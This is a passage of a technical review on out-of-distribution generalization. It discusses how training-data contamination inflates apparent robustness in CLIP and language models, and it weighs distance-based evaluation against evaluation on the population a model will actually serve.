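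The size of the shift doesn't explain the failures well. One of the ten methods became less reliable as corruptions grew more severe, but nine worked on NICO++, where the backgrounds change a lot. The agreement method's failure on Camelyon17 is easier to understand, since it relies on a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and Miller and colleagues had found none there.

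Yu and colleagues tested whether spurious correlations were responsible by running five of the methods separately on each class in PACS. Each of these groups also contains a single class, but has no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the methods don't always fail on small, one-class groups. The comparison is loose because PACS differs from the other three datasets in many ways.

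It also leaves out COTT, because the five methods it includes had to work without a variety of labels. COTT may have a simpler problem with the last three datasets. In CelebA, for example, everyone in the test group is blond, while most people in the training data are not. A model that labels the whole test group correctly therefore predicts "blond" much more often than that label appears in the training data, and COTT treats this difference as a sign of low accuracy.

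## CLIP and language models: when the training data cover much of the web

Salaudeen and colleagues couldn't tell whether vision-language models resist spurious correlations or had seen similar images in training. The same doubt affects most OOD tests of models pretrained on web data. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, contains about 50,000 drawings from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It is an OOD test for a classifier trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. But the web is full of drawings, so the same test may be closer to ID for a model trained on web images.

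### How CLIP came to look robust

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class and picking the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the classes. *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small version of CLIP scored 59.7% on ImageNet-R, the collection of artworks and cartoons. The ResNet-50 that Dünkel and colleagues trained on ImageNet scored 27.3%. The set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

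Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above the line fitted to the ID and OOD accuracies of ImageNet classifiers. CLIP lies well above the line on drawings and artworks, and many papers took this as evidence that it generalizes to unfamiliar data. A 2022 study by Fang and colleagues traced the advantage to CLIP's training data, rather than to its captions or training method, but did not establish what was special about the data. Training on a huge variety of photographs may have taught CLIP to recognize a fox in any style, or CLIP may have seen many drawings of foxes.

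A 2023 study removed the training images most similar to the test images, and CLIP still did well, which seemed to rule out the second explanation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that this check was too narrow. It addressed sample contamination, where the training data contain the test images or near-copies of them, but not domain contamination, where the training data contain other images from the same domain. For example, deleting every copy of a test drawing of a fox leaves other drawings in place. The 2023 training set still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images after the similar images were removed.

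### Separating photographs from renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues call such images renditions. To measure the effect of renditions, they needed a web dataset without any. They started with LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images made by removing near-duplicates from a larger collection, and sorted it in three steps.

First, they labelled 19,000 of the images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A picture that kept fine texture, such as fur, counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. A photograph of a tattooed arm counted as ambiguous. Second, they trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels. Third, they set the classifiers' thresholds high enough that, on a validation set, 98% of the images accepted as natural and 98% of those accepted as renditions were classified correctly.

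Such strict thresholds discard most of the data. In LAION-200M, 28.4% of images met the threshold for natural images and 7.9% met the one for renditions. These became LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. With ordinary thresholds, the estimated share of renditions was 13.9%. Renditions make up only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training images, and removing them made no significant difference to a ResNet-50.

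The test sets needed cleaning too. Of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R that they labelled by hand, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained the same small CLIP model from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images. To make the mixtures, they replaced some of the natural images with renditions. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

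| Training data | Share of renditions | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Mixture with 13 million renditions | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Mixture with 16 million renditions | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 8% to 14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. The ratio was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't close the gap. The comparison also avoids the main problem with ID baselines in WILDS, because it uses the same test set for every model, so differences in test difficulty can't explain the results.

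Models seem to learn something about drawings from photographs, though much less than CLIP's original scores suggested. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 17.8% on the rendition tests, where guessing would score below 1% because there are hundreds of classes. Some of that score may come from renditions that the classifier missed, since even a 2% error rate would leave about a million unwanted images in LAION-Natural. Still, Mayilvahanan and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

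The finding also covers only shifts in style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result in other domains but tested none. Style is convenient to study because people can usually tell a drawing from a photograph. Removing everything that resembles slides from a particular hospital from the training data would be much harder.

### Exposure as a matter of degree

The mixtures contain different numbers of renditions, so they show how accuracy depends on the amount of exposure. A modest amount brought most of the benefit. The first 13 million renditions raised accuracy on such images by 23 points, or about 1.8 points per million, and the next 3 million added 1.3 points, or about 0.4 per million. Both mixtures lowered accuracy on photographs by about a point or less. The random sample contained roughly half as many renditions as the first mixture and led to almost as high an accuracy on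 them, although its many ambiguous images, some of them partly drawn, probably helped.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also looked for the ratio of natural images to renditions that gave the best overall accuracy on both. Their text gives a range of one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image. An even mix falls within both ranges. They report that the best range was the same for training sets of different sizes, though they had only 16 million renditions and so couldn't test large sets.

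Another experiment kept the number of natural images fixed while adding renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The number of renditions is therefore an incomplete measure of exposure, because its effect depends on what else is in the training data. The distance from a test rendition to the nearest training renditions would not capture this effect, because it leaves out the natural images.

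### Changing the tests

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found a smaller version of the same problem in the DomainBed test suite. When the held-out domain is photographs, it is hardly new to the networks, because they have usually had supervised pretraining on a million labelled photographs from ImageNet.

To find out how much this matters, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50. Linear probing trains only the last layer and keeps the pretrained features, while fine-tuning trains the whole network. If a network's success on a new domain came from what it learned in the training domains, fine-tuning should work better than linear probing. The table orders seven test domains by feature distance (FID) from ImageNet.

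| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

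Linear probing does better than fine-tuning on the three domains closest to ImageNet. On the others, fine-tuning does better, by a margin that grows with distance from ImageNet. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of leakage from the pretraining data. The trend is impressively steady, but most of it comes from the difference between the two datasets, PACS and Office-Home, which have 7 and 65 classes respectively.

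They recommend training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. With self-supervised networks, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4% for one ResNet-50 and by 68.0% to 61.0% for a vision transformer. This support is weaker than it looks because the networks may simply have features that a single new layer can't use well. The leading self-supervised methods also train on ImageNet's photographs, so the images still leak even though the labels no longer do.

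Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several domains, to reduce the advantage researchers gain by choosing a model's settings based on the test data. Settings that suit one test domain may not suit another. Using three test domains instead of one cut this advantage by 35% to 79%. The advantage was small even with one domain, at 0.07 to 1.26 points, so pretraining is probably the more serious source of test-data leakage.

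Training from scratch is a fair way to compare training methods, but it doesn't measure how CLIP itself would cope with unfamiliar data. To measure this, Son and colleagues propose two harder tests. In one, they fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and test it on 33 other datasets, each with an OOD score. The score averages two measures, one of how unfamiliar the images are and one of how clearly the class names differ from ImageNet's. Fine-tuning tended to help less, or to hurt, on datasets with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.76. For the image measure alone, the correlation was only −0.10.

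However, these scores measure distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's pretraining data. Images of logos could be far from ImageNet but very common on the web. On the datasets with the highest scores, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. We would expect this if CLIP had learned to recognize such images during pretraining and then lost that ability during fine-tuning, so the test may measure forgetting more than performance on unseen data.

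In the second test, Son and colleagues tried to remove CLIP's knowledge of a domain. They trained CLIP until its features for images from DomainNet, a collection in six styles, resembled its features for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its quick doodles from 12.1% to 0.3%. But accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%. Judging by the results for LAION-Natural, a model that had never seen sketches should score far lower than that, so the unlearned model is a poor substitute for one.

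It still exposes a weakness in some robust fine-tuning methods. MIRO, for example, raised the unlearned model's accuracy on ImageNet from 48.8% to 74.1% but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 52.7% to 33.2%. Son and colleagues' own method, which trains CLIP to recognize styles so that its classifier can ignore them, raised accuracy on both, to 75.1% on ImageNet and 62.2% on ImageNet-R.

### Language models and undisclosed data

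Researchers could examine LAION because it is public. Most language models come with much less information about their training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases whose weights are available. Only three met the criterion for describing the mix of domains in the training data, and none met the criterion for reporting overlap between training and test data. The criteria are strict, and some developers who reported overlap for a few benchmarks got no credit. Still, for most of these models, an outsider can't establish what would count as an OOD test.

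Small models trained from scratch avoid the problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on simple machine-written stories with essentially no typing errors, then added errors to a chosen percentage of words in the test stories. The training stories provide a known reference, and the percentage of words with errors sets the degree of shift, but the experiment covers only a toy model.

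Models with public training data allow more realistic studies. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely the word frequencies in a training corpus match those in a benchmark. If P(w) is the frequency of a word w in the corpus and Q(w) its frequency in the benchmark, their measure is

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) depends only on the benchmark, so differences in UCE between corpora come entirely from the KL divergence. The divergence stays finite here because large corpora contain nearly all of a benchmark's words. If UCE is one bit lower for one corpus than for another, the benchmark's words are, on a geometric average, twice as frequent in the first corpus.

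Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.4 billion parameters on three web corpora and compared them on eight benchmarks. On every benchmark, corpora with lower UCE gave higher accuracy. The corpora also differ in quality and genre, so this comparison alone doesn't show that word frequencies matter. In a better-controlled experiment, they ranked the documents within one corpus by their effect on UCE for seven benchmarks. They trained models on the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the documents, or on all of them, always with 70 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost exactly linearly as UCE fell, by about 14 points per bit. Four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

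The straight line is based on only five levels of filtering. UCE also ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same text. UCE probably works because documents with the right words tend to cover the right subjects. The result for the four other benchmarks shows that training on data closer to one test doesn't make a model better in general.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured exposure to individual facts instead. They asked models to expand abbreviations from medical notes and estimated how many documents in the training corpora used each abbreviation in its medical sense. Across 147 pairs of abbreviation and meaning, this count correlated with accuracy at 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model. Larger models needed fewer examples, so a count that is high enough for one model can be too low for another.

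The link between exposure and accuracy also depends on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reports that matching word sequences in the training data mattered for factual questions but had no significant effect on school mathematics problems. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on invented languages. The researchers searched eight training corpora for strings from the test questions and answers, and concluded that the models couldn't plausibly have succeeded by recalling the answers.

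### Duplicates and near neighbours

Both kinds of contamination occur in language models too. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of sample contamination, in which a model scored 99.6% on a test set whose 753 rows were all in its training corpus. Exposure to the same test can also change between versions of a model. According to *Gaperon* (2025), an estimated 1% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known general knowledge test, appear exactly in the training data of OLMo-1 and 24% in that of OLMo-2, which makes MMLU a weaker test of how OLMo-2 handles new questions.

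Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words, which are harder to detect than verbatim copies. In the public training data of Olmo 3, they found at least one such duplicate for every problem in a set of short programming exercises and for 76% of the problems in a set of competition tasks. No standard method of removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

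They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, with equal gains on both halves. This resembles domain contamination, since training on some questions improved the model's accuracy on others of the same type. In a more realistic test, reworded questions made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than without them. For Olmo 3, part of that difference came from the comparison model getting worse during training.

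Spiesberger and colleagues found no clear gain from training examples that were close to MuSR questions in a representation space but weren't duplicates. Accuracy was 68.6% with one set and 65.3% with another. Nearness in a representation space can therefore be a poor measure of useful exposure, although Kim and colleagues found that a much cruder distance worked well. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues changed the whole pretraining corpus, while Spiesberger and colleagues added a small set of examples to a model that had already been trained.

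### Distance from what was seen, or the population of use

One response is to drop the ID and OOD labels and describe generalization by distance. In the blog post *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 calls generalization a continuous spectrum that depends on how far a task lies from what the model saw in training and how heavily its developers optimized it for similar tasks. This fits the evidence better than a two-way division. CLIP's accuracy on renditions varied with the share of renditions in its training data, and language models' accuracy on medical abbreviations varied with the number of relevant documents. A distance can also help explain a failure, and predict one before anyone has collected test data.

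No single distance measures the shift between training and test data. The share of renditions, word frequency, document counts and closeness in a representation space all measure exposure, but they don't always give the same result. Each also requires access to the training data, which isn't available for most of the models people use.

The alternative starts from the people and places a model is meant to serve. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the deployment distribution defines the population to which a claim about a system applies. In their main example, automated driving, a safety record from certain roads, weather and traffic supports a claim about those conditions, but a claim about other conditions requires more evidence. They don't propose dropping the ID/OOD label, but their argument makes it unnecessary for this purpose.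 A hospital that wants to know how well a model reads its notes needs a fair sample of those notes, whatever the model was trained on.

The medical abbreviations can rank quite differently under the two views. Dolma is one of the training corpora that Jia and colleagues searched, and the last column counts appearances in a collection of hospital discharge notes.

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimate) | Appearances in hospital notes |
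|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | Heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | Afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| EOMI | Extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| AFIB | Atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

The correlation between the two counts was 0.15 across the 100 abbreviations in this test. Judged by distance from the training data, HKS and AVSS are the hardest items here, and EOMI is easier. But EOMI matters most to the hospital, because a model that misreads it will do so far more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was the only model tested that did not fail on AVSS. It got 96% of the 100 abbreviations right, so this gap may be closing, but the mismatch between web text and hospital notes remains.

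The deployment view is better for deciding whether to use a model. It works for models with secret training data, and it gives common cases the weight they have in practice. It also answers an objection that Spiesberger and colleagues raise against their own work, that developers may not need OOD generalization if they can include all common tasks in the training data. If a model handles the tasks its users give it, it makes little difference to them whether it was trained on similar ones.

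But the test sample has to be fresh. If the hospital tests a model on old notes it was trained on, the score will overstate how well the model does on notes from next month's patients. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single population of use, so its developer would have to decide which major uses to include and test each one separately.

The deployment view is least useful when the population is about to change. A hospital planning to open a burns unit has no notes from burns patients to test with. Jia and colleagues suggest that one could estimate a model's performance in a medical subspecialty from the training corpora alone. If the model's training data are public, the hospital could count how often the unit's abbreviations appear in them and get a rough warning of which ones the model is likely to misread.
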